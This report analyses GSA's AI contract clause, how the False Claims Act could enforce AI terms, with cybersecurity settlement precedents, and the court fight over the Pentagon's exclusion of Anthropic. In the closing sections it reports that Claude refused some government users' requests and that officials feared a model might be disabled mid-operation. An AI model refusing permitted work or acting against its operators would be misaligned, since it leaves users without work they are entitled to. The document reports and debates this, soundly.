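Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) gives the fullest comparison of the June draft with the March text. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, covers the final version. Together with Will's article and the March text, they show that GSA loosened some terms and tightened others.

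| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", with no definition | Contracts where an LLM processes government data, except common commercial products and incidental functions | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Conflict with vendor terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, including over click-through terms |
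| Testing | Agency can run its own automated tests at any time and need not reveal its methods | Same, but the agency must reveal them if it takes adverse action over bias | Agency can test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
| Notice of harmful model changes | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Within 7 days, or as soon as practicable if unplanned | Within 7 days |
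| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI service provider | Separate clauses for four types of supplier | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap as a percentage of contract value | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

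The March draft could have covered a consulting firm that used an AI tool to help write a report. The final clause excludes a contractor's internal tools if the government neither receives nor accesses them, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The June draft exempted LLMs inside common products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers LLM-enabled document and productivity tools.

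**Vendor terms.** Companies usually sell AI under their own standard terms, and all three versions of the clause override those terms where the two conflict. This would have had large effects under the March draft, which licensed the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The same issue arose in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. GSA removed both provisions in June.

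The seven-day notice covers model changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards, or degrade performance or truthfulness. The vendor has to notice the effect and judge it material, so an agency will depend on the vendor's monitoring unless it runs its own tests. The two drafts also required 30 days' notice before certain planned changes, such as adding a new AI provider.

Under Executive Order 14319, a vendor should pay the cost of removing its model if an agency terminates the contract for noncompliance after allowing a reasonable period to fix the problem. The March draft included this charge but left out the period. The June draft restored it, and the charge applies only if the vendor receives specific written notice and fails to fix the problem. The final cap is 25 percent of the affected order, so if an agency cancels a $4 million order for cause and spends $1.5 million replacing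 the model, the contractor owes at most $1 million. Because one GSA contract can support many orders, this cap will often be much lower than 25 percent of the whole contract.

An agency may now suspend its use of a model at any time, without waiting for a performance problem. An official unhappy with a model's politics would probably find this easier than proving that the vendor failed to use reasonable efforts, which would be slow and uncertain. GSA lightened the vendor's duty but kept its own power to test and widened its power to suspend. Vendors that want to keep the business may pay more attention to those powers than to the wording of the duty.

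### What the commenters asked for

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Much of the criticism concerned who should be responsible for a model that several companies help supply. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, told GSA that it was irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Nvidia objected that the flow-down terms would apply even to a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and never sees government data. Nvidia argued that such a developer could not comply, so the clause would exclude its models from government work. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, also called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026).

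The final text resolves most of Nvidia's objection. A company now counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data, so a publisher should fall outside the definition if a contractor downloads its model and runs it on the contractor's own servers. GSA also dropped the flow-down of foreign-control terms for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. That exception does not cover models with only public weights, which include many of the best-known downloadable models.

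Palantir got less, because the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" in vetting its subcontractors. Will considers this stricter than the "due diligence" in the June draft. But it is still only a duty to try, which is easier to meet than a guarantee of what another company's model will do.

Industry and civil society groups both objected to the Unbiased AI Principles, but for different reasons. BSA, a software trade association, considered them infeasible. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, wrote that contractors who only operate someone else's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked GSA to remove the requirements,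 which they called ill-defined. The four groups also credited GSA with improvements since March, including better safeguards for government data.

GSA removed most references to the principles from the clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). She thought they showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. But contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. The clause no longer lists the principles, so vendors have to look them up in the executive order or M-26-04.

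Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias but did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worried that officials could reject a vendor by labelling its content ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology had a similar concern about the duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, since an administration could interpret those words broadly to advance its own agenda. He still thought the shorter text left less room for political misuse than the drafts. The testing and suspension powers in the final clause give some support to both concerns, although agencies have not had the clause long enough to show how they will use it.

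Other edits closely match individual requests. At GSA's listening session in July, Tillipman proposed three tests for deciding whether information about the government's use of AI needs protection: whether it exists because of government use, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether someone could infer this from several records together when no single one shows it. GSA's new definition of "government usage context" uses almost the same tests. PSC's request for a phased timetable was less successful. GSA updated the memo containing the clause on 28 September and made the clause mandatory from 19 October, three weeks later.

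### Rules without full rulemaking

GSA put the clause into force through a class deviation. Federal purchasing rules let an agency depart from the standard text for a single contract or a whole class of contracts. A deviation remains policy until the agency withdraws it or replaces it with a formal regulation. In an April memo, GSA (2026) told its purchasing staff to follow deviation text instead of the corresponding published regulation, and allowed deviations to add language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires. GSA can therefore turn White House policy into contract language without first completing a formal rule.

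Contractors with existing contracts still have to agree to the change. GSA planned to include the clause in an update of the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. GSA sends contract holders a "mass modification" when it makes such an update, and the law firm Bradley (2026) expected them to have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts. A company can refuse, but one that depends on federal sales has little practical choice.

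There are good practical reasons to move quickly. Formal purchasing rules often take a year or more, and M-26-04 lasts only two years unless OMB extends it. Vendors also change their models every few months, so a clause that is easy to revise has some appeal. GSA still took two rounds of written comments, held a public session and rewrote much of the text in response.

Critics object that these steps were voluntary. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* explained that the March draft came through an update to Schedule contracts, with a short comment period and no formal rulemaking. In June GSA published a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. But GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) described that draft as a way to gather feedback before a deviation,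 formal rulemaking or both. In a full rulemaking, GSA would normally publish the final rule with its responses to significant comments. For the deviation, it did not plan to post even a line-by-line comparison with the earlier text.

The late changes are the best evidence for this objection. The June draft did not include the power to suspend a model "at any time" or the express coverage of document tools, so nobody could comment on either before GSA adopted them. GSA has promised a comment period when it turns the deviation into a regulation, but as of early October it had given no date, and the clause applies in the meantime.

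Palantir made the more basic argument that GSA has no independent authority to issue a rule for the whole government. GSA can reasonably reply that its clause covers only contracts it administers, and that any buyer may set terms for its own contracts. GSA's position seems legally stronger, but the distinction is less reassuring in practice because so many agencies buy through GSA, although some companies warned that they might look for federal business elsewhere.

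Before any of these memoranda, the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that the design of a machine-learning system contains policy choices, such as which errors to tolerate. When an agency buys the system, it leaves those choices to the vendor, with little public participation or reasoned explanation. They wanted agencies to make the important choices through something closer to administrative procedure. GSA's clause addresses their concern about leaving design choices to vendors, since the government now states what it wants from the design. The deviation only partly addressed their concern about procedure, because the public took part but GSA did not have to explain why it accepted some arguments and rejected others.

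### Does the FAR have an AI clause?

As of early December 2026, the FAR itself does not appear to have a clause setting terms for AI vendors. GSA's clause is in the agency's own supplement, Energy's comes from an acquisition letter, and the Pentagon's language consists of templates. As of late October, no federal acquisition rule covered how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

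The FAR is being rewritten, which could provide an opening. A 2025 executive order told officials to simplify it, and agencies began using new text through class deviations before the formal rules were ready. The Department of Commerce (2025), for example, adopted revised language for all 53 parts of the FAR with one deviation. GSA's handling of its AI clause was therefore fairly normal for federal purchasing at the time.

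The FAR Council (OMB's procurement office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA) began formal rulemaking on the new FAR in June 2026 by issuing four proposed rules. One of them, Case 2026-001 (FAR Council, 2026), includes Part 39 on information technology, the most natural place for an AI clause. Until the Council adopts such a clause, a vendor that sells the same model to several agencies has to check each contract to find out what it has promised.

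## What can happen to a contractor that breaks such a term?

Usually the agency asks the contractor to fix the problem, and the matter ends there. If the contractor doesn't fix it, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract, and in serious cases the government can bar the company from federal work for years. A company that lied about its compliance also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act for three times what the government lost.

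No public lawsuit of that last kind appears to have involved an AI requirement yet. The closest precedent comes from the cybersecurity requirements that the Pentagon wrote into its contracts. Failures to meet them have led to at least ten settlements since 2022.

### What the agency can do under the contract

An agency normally starts by demanding a correction. Under the standard terms for commercial services, it can make the contractor redo defective work at no extra charge, or seek a lower price if redoing the work would not fix the problem. An AI vendor might have to retune a model or rewrite the model's standing instructions.

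The agency can also refuse to pay for a service that does not meet the contract. It doesn't need a court order to do this, so the vendor has to start any legal dispute. The vendor first submits a claim to the contracting officer and can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

Termination for default (called "for cause" when the product is commercial) is more serious. The contracting officer often sends a "cure notice" first, which typically gives the contractor at least ten days to fix the failure. After termination, the contractor may owe the extra cost of a replacement, and the termination goes on a record that other agencies consult before awarding contracts. But the agency has to prove the default. If it can't, judges normally treat the termination as one "for convenience", a no-fault termination that requires the government to pay for the work done.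 An agency can also terminate for convenience from the start, which will often be easier when the term is vague, as neutrality is, because nobody has to prove a breach.

Suspension and debarment generally stop every executive agency from giving the company new work. A suspension is temporary, while the government investigates or a legal case proceeds, and a debarment generally lasts up to three years. The grounds for debarment include fraud and a wilful or repeated failure to perform. The official who decides is supposed to protect the government, not to punish, so a company that has replaced the people responsible and fixed its controls can often avoid debarment. The government also has separate powers to exclude a supplier on security grounds. Debarment could ruin a company that depends on federal contracts, but a large AI developer with mostly private customers would lose much less.

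### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the Act in 1863 to deal with dishonest suppliers to the Union army. To win, the government has to prove four things:

1. **A claim.** Someone asked for federal money. An invoice counts, and a subcontractor's invoice to the main contractor can count too.
2. **Falsity.** The claim, or a statement supporting it, was false or misleading.
3. **Knowledge.** The company knew this, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The government need not prove that anyone intended to defraud it, but an honest mistake is not enough.
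4. **Materiality.** The falsehood was capable of influencing the decision to pay.

The Supreme Court explained materiality in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts had died after treatment at a mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, for specific types of therapy, and her parents sued under the Act. The Court held that a bill can be false because of what it omits, at least if it describes particular services and the omitted breach makes that description misleading.

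But the Court also called the materiality test "demanding". Whether the government made the requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. Judges also consider how serious the breach was and whether the government usually refuses to pay over such breaches. If officials knew about a breach and paid in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

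OMB advises agencies to call the Unbiased AI Principles "material" in contracts. The label helps, but if an agency sees that a vendor's test results are incomplete and then pays the next six invoices without complaint, a court would probably give more weight to the payments.

A losing defendant pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty of about $14,300 to $28,600 (2025 figures) for each false claim. A company that reports itself within 30 days and cooperates fully may pay only double the loss.

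Private people can start these cases. A whistleblower files the complaint under seal, which keeps it from the defendant and the public while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. The whistleblower gets 15 to 25% of any money recovered if the department takes over and 25 to 30% if it does not.

### A false statement about testing

Suppose an AI vendor sells an agency a language model for $6 million and sends 12 monthly invoices of $500,000. The contract requires a bias test with matched prompts before the first invoice. The product manager skips the test, which would have cost $150,000, and signs a statement that the company ran it. An engineer on the evaluation team knows this.

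Falsity is easy to prove, because the company has no test records. The manager's knowledge counts as the company's, and the invoices are the claims. The agency shows materiality with evidence that it rejected another bidder for lacking test results.

The amount the vendor owes depends mostly on how the court measures the loss. If an untested model was worth 10% less than a tested one, the agency lost $600,000. Tripling that gives $1.8 million, and the 12 penalties add between $172,000 and $343,000, for a total of roughly $2 million. If the government persuades the court that the untested model was worth nothing to the agency, the loss is the full $6 million and the vendor owes a little over $18 million. If the Justice Department took over the case, the engineer would receive roughly $300,000 to $500,000 of the $2 million total.

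On these numbers, and ignoring legal fees and debarment, skipping the test saves money only if the chance of getting caught is below about 7%. The chance may well be higher than that when a well-informed engineer stands to gain several hundred thousand dollars.

Suppose the vendor ran the test and stated that its model "does not favour any political viewpoint". A user complains that the answers about taxation lean to one side. The government needs a way to measure neutrality to prove the statement was false, and OMB has not set one. Two reasonable sets of test questions could give opposite results. The vendor can also say it believed its statement, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether an honest difference of expert opinion can make a statement false.

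A listed security control is much simpler to check. For example, an auditor can find out in an afternoon whether staff need a second form of identification to log in. So the duties to test and disclose are probably easier to enforce through the Act than the principles they are meant to serve.

Vagueness is not a complete defence in practice, though. In April 2026 IBM paid about $17 million to settle allegations that its diversity programmes broke the anti-discrimination terms of its federal contracts. *DOJ Announces First False Claims Act Settlement Under Civil Rights Fraud Initiative* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the settlement as the first publicly known result of the administration's plan to use the False Claims Act for civil rights enforcement. Deloitte and Lockheed Martin have since settled similar cases that whistleblowers started, according to Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI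 Deals Stress Whistleblower Role*. Discrimination law has decades of court rulings behind it, so its meaning is more settled than that of ideological neutrality. But a company under investigation may prefer to settle than risk a court ruling, even over a vague term, and Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes an administration that uses the Act to pursue its policy and political goals.

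### How a security catalogue became binding

NIST Special Publication 800-171, published in 2015, lists security requirements for companies that keep sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings of a weapon part, on their own computers. The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements. Like the NIST AI RMF, the publication does not bind any company by itself.

The Pentagon made it binding through clause 252.204-7012 in the defence supplement to the FAR. The clause required contractors to implement the requirements by the end of 2017, report cyber incidents, and put the same term into subcontracts that involve such information. It did not require anyone to check whether they complied. A company promised to comply by signing the contract, and the Pentagon mostly relied on that promise.

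From the end of November 2020, a new rule required companies to assess themselves and post a score in a government database before they could win new contracts. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance. The lowest possible score is minus 203. These scores gave prosecutors a specific number that could be wrong, which they had mostly lacked before.

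### The settlements

| Contractor | Date | Amount | What the government or a whistleblower alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misstated its compliance, partly with an earlier version of the clause |
| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Did not meet the requirements on 15 contracts |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104; a consultant later calculated minus 142 |
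| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a noncompliant internal system for work on 29 contracts |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Did not implement some of the controls |
| Georgia Tech | September 2025 | $875,000 | Ran a research lab without antivirus software and reported a false score |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | About $420,000 | Did not protect technical drawings adequately |
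| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Reported a perfect 110; auditors found minus 170 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Did not meet the requirements of one contract |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Stored sensitive data in an unprotected cloud service and lacked security plans |

The Aerojet case shows how materiality works when an entire industry falls short of cybersecurity requirements. Brian Markus, the company's former senior director of cybersecurity, sued in 2015, and the Justice Department declined to take over. Aerojet argued that the government already knew contractors did not fully comply. The judge let the case continue because the extent of a company's shortfall could still have mattered to the officials who awarded the contracts. The company settled on the second day of trial, and Markus received $2.61 million.

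Other cases involved inaccurate scores. MORSECORP learned from its consultant in July 2022 that its score was far too high, but did not correct it for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena. A lawyer quoted in Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026) called the case "almost a roadmap of what not to do". LOGZONE's error was even larger. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that government auditors in 2024 scored the company 280 points lower than it had scored itself.

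In ILC's case the whistleblower was again a former director of cybersecurity, Philip Root, who will receive $2.35 million, or 18%. The alleged failures lasted from 2018 to 2024. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet* (Starks, 2026) quotes ILC Dover's parent company, Ingersoll Rand, as saying that it found the problem after buying the firm in June 2024 and had fixed it by October. ILC could apparently have complied within months, but did so only after a new owner looked into it.

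Buyers and investors have a direct reason to check a contractor's compliance. Nightwing took on liability when it bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business, and Mayer Brown (2026) concluded that a buyer should investigate such liability before the purchase. Gallant, a private equity firm, was a party to the Aero Turbine settlement because it held a controlling stake in the company, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors*.

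The government does not need to show that hackers stole anything. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official in charge of these cases, said in January 2026 that they are "not about data breaches" but about misrepresentations (ComplexDiscovery, *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*, 2026). By the same reasoning, an AI vendor could be liable for lying about a safety test even if its model never harmed anyone.

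The ten settlements total about $42 million over more than four years, while the government's settlements and judgments under the Act came to $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025 alone, mostly from healthcare (Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review*). Honeywell's $2 million is very small for a company of its size. Settlements normally come without an admission of liability, so the allegations remain unproven. None of the ten produced a final court ruling on whether these security requirements are material.

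### Did contractors comply?

The evidence is patchy, and no study measured the same group of companies before and after a change in the rules.

| What companies had to do | Evidence | Sample | Who did or paid for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to comply (audit of 2019) | Deficiencies at the contractors assessed | 9 | The Pentagon's Inspector General |
| The same, on older research contracts (audit of 2022) | Inconsistent implementation | 10 | The Pentagon's Inspector General |
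| Post a score (survey of 2022) | 87% had scores below 70 | 300 | CyberSheath, which sells compliance services |
| Prepare for certification (data from mid-2026) | 1,042 certified, or 1.4% | About 76,598 companies that needed it | The accreditation body, quoted by an IT vendor |

The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in 2019 that contractors had problems with basic security measures such as using strong passwords and addressing known vulnerabilities. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* explains that the auditors selected 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts they could evaluate for this purpose. Nine contractors are too few to reliably estimate the rate of noncompliance in an industry of about 200,000 companies, but they show that signing a contract did not guarantee compliance.

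In its 2022 audit of universities and other research contractors, the DoD Inspector General cited contracting officers' failure to verify compliance as a cause. The rule on posting scores did not cover these contracts because it applied only to new awards and extensions.

CyberSheath stood to gain commercially from a bad result, and its survey relied on companies' own reports. But self-reported scores tend to be too high, as LOGZONE's was, so the true figures may have been worse. The settlements cannot show a trend either, because they depend on which violations whistleblowers report and which cases the Justice Department pursues.

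### Outside certification, and its suspension

The Pentagon responded to the 2019 audit with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It added almost no new security requirements for most companies. Its purpose was to check that they met the existing ones. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

- **Level 1** covers less sensitive contract information. Companies assess themselves against 15 basic requirements every year.
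- **Level 2** covers the 110 requirements. Some companies may assess themselves every three years, but those with defence-related information need an assessment by an accredited outside organisation.
- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government assessors do the checking.

At every CMMC level, someone at the company must also affirm each year that the company still complies. Hogan Lovells (2026) expected these statements to make it easier to establish liability under the False Claims Act, since each one could be false. Making a CMMC level a condition of winning the contract should also help the government prove that a false statement was material.

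The Pentagon started work on the scheme in 2019, simplified it in 2021 after small businesses complained about the cost, and finished the main rule in October 2024. Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow a year later.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, suspended the outside assessments. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that more than 100,000 companies needed one and only around 100 assessors were approved. Even with the lower count of 76,598 companies, each assessor would have had more than 700 to assess. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. The government's own staff were not ready either. By September 2025, 267 had taken the introductory course, which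 the programme office hoped about 113,000 would take within a year of the launch.

Cost was the other reason. The Pentagon's 2021 estimates for a single assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration later estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026), and officials feared that small suppliers would leave defence work.

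The 110 requirements still apply, as do self-assessments and occasional government audits. A company can post a Level 2 self-assessment score as low as 88 if the missing items are minor, and it then has 180 days to close the gaps. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the suspension may increase False Claims Act risk, because the government now relies mainly on companies' own statements. By late October a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but outside certification had not resumed.

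The Pentagon spent about seven years trying to move from trusting contractors to verifying their compliance, even though an auditor can mostly mark each item in the standard as met or not met. It would be harder for an outsider to verify that an AI vendor has met its duties, because there is no agreed list of items to check and models change every few months.

### Has anyone used the Act over an AI requirement?

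Lawyers have been expecting False Claims Act cases over AI contract terms for some time. Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, pointed to the rise in the potential value of federal AI contracts from about $356 million to $4.6 billion in a single year. But as of early December 2026, no public settlement or judgment under the Act appears to rest on a breach of an AI-specific contract term.

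The lack of public cases is weak evidence that vendors are complying or that the False Claims Act does not cover them. The Energy Department's clause dates from May 2026 and GSA's took effect in October, so vendors have had little time to break them, and employees have had even less time to notice and find a lawyer. A whistleblower's complaint can also stay under seal for years, so someone may already have filed one.

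## Can government buying power override a developer's own safety rules?

The government can refuse to buy from a developer that insists on its own safety rules. In September 2026 a federal appeals court also let the Department of War bar its contractors from using models from one such developer, Anthropic, in military work. Anthropic lost that case but has kept its rules.

### When a usage policy binds

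A usage policy is a developer's list of forbidden uses of its models. It binds nobody outside the company until a customer accepts it in a contract. The developer can then cut off or sue a customer who breaks it. The developer sets and enforces these terms, whereas the government sets and enforces the contract clauses described so far.

Anthropic's policy for military users was hard to enforce. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's commercial Claude models have three layers of protection: training the model to behave in certain ways, safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy that customers agree to. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

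The court called the military policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model. If an officer had tried a forbidden use, Claude might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told the company.

### From a contract term to an exclusion

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The department did not at first treat these bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement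 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

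The negotiations then broke down quickly:

- 9 January 2026: Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which the department buys AI services.
- 24 February: Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
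- 26 February: Amodei refused in a public statement.
- 27 February: President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.
- 3 March: Hegseth made the designation formal under two different statutes. Anthropic received notice the next day, and the department soon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.
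- 9 March: Anthropic sued in Washington and in San Francisco.

The department gave most of its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company wanted an operational veto, that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports connected this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

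### The 2018 supply chain statute

The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As the D.C. Circuit explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Act allows the head of an agency to refuse to contract with a supplier of information technology and to stop contractors from using that supplier for the agency's work. The agency head must first find in writing that national security requires this step to reduce a supply chain risk and that no less intrusive measure would reasonably do.

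A "supply chain risk" is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The act's purpose or effect must be to surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate what the product does. Much of the case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate".

The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts. It can delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must provide them as soon as practicable. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. No other court can review an action under this part of the statute.

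Agencies have rarely used these powers. The legal blog Notice & Comment contrasted the department's choice with the ordinary procurement channels it could have used to wind down the relationship. An ordinary termination would have ended Anthropic's direct contracts but would not by itself have removed Claude from other contractors' products.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

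On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The department could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed.

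Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions indefinitely. He also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of taking less intrusive measures, and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's procedural and constitutional arguments. It found that even if the department should have given notice earlier, the mistake was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, responded, and failed to change Hegseth's mind. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

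Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to narrower threats.

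Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to help design a nerve agent and says so publicly. This design change denies a function, so it seems to meet the majority's definition. It would not meet Henderson's, because the developer deceived nobody. Even under the majority's definition, an official could exclude the developer only after finding that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough. But the court asked for little detail on milder measures, so this requirement may not restrain officials much.

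### The ruling in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin had ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. Her case concerned the announcements of 27 February and the other designation, which Hegseth made under an older and narrower statute.

| | D.C. Circuit | Northern District of California |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
| Who can pose the risk | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
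| Systems at stake | Information technology in general | National security systems |
| Notice | Later notice was enough | The Constitution required notice beforehand |
| Free speech | No retaliation | Unlawful retaliation |
| Result | Exclusion stands | Designation set aside |

Lin held that the older statute is about covert acts, so openly stated contract terms could not make Anthropic an adversary. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The department conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

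Anthropic won only in part. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused his terms, which supports Katsas's view. But Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the company's risk had grown, and Hegseth's announcement attacked its "rhetoric" and "ideology", which supports Lin's. The timing doesn't settle which view is right, because Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism came in the same statement.

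### A supplier's veto or unchecked power?

The government argues that a commander has to know before an operation whether the software will work. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad intentions, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and a disagreement with a supplier during an operation could lead to deaths. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban.

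Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president who misuses military technology but not a company's executives. Katsas wrote that the president and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Keeping Claude in contractors' systems would preserve much of that uncertainty even if the department bought nothing directly from Anthropic.

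Anthropic objects to the penalty the Pentagon imposed. It has never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, because he needs no evidence of hostility or bad motive. A company that bargains hard over a safety limit could lose its subcontracts as well as the contract it was negotiating.

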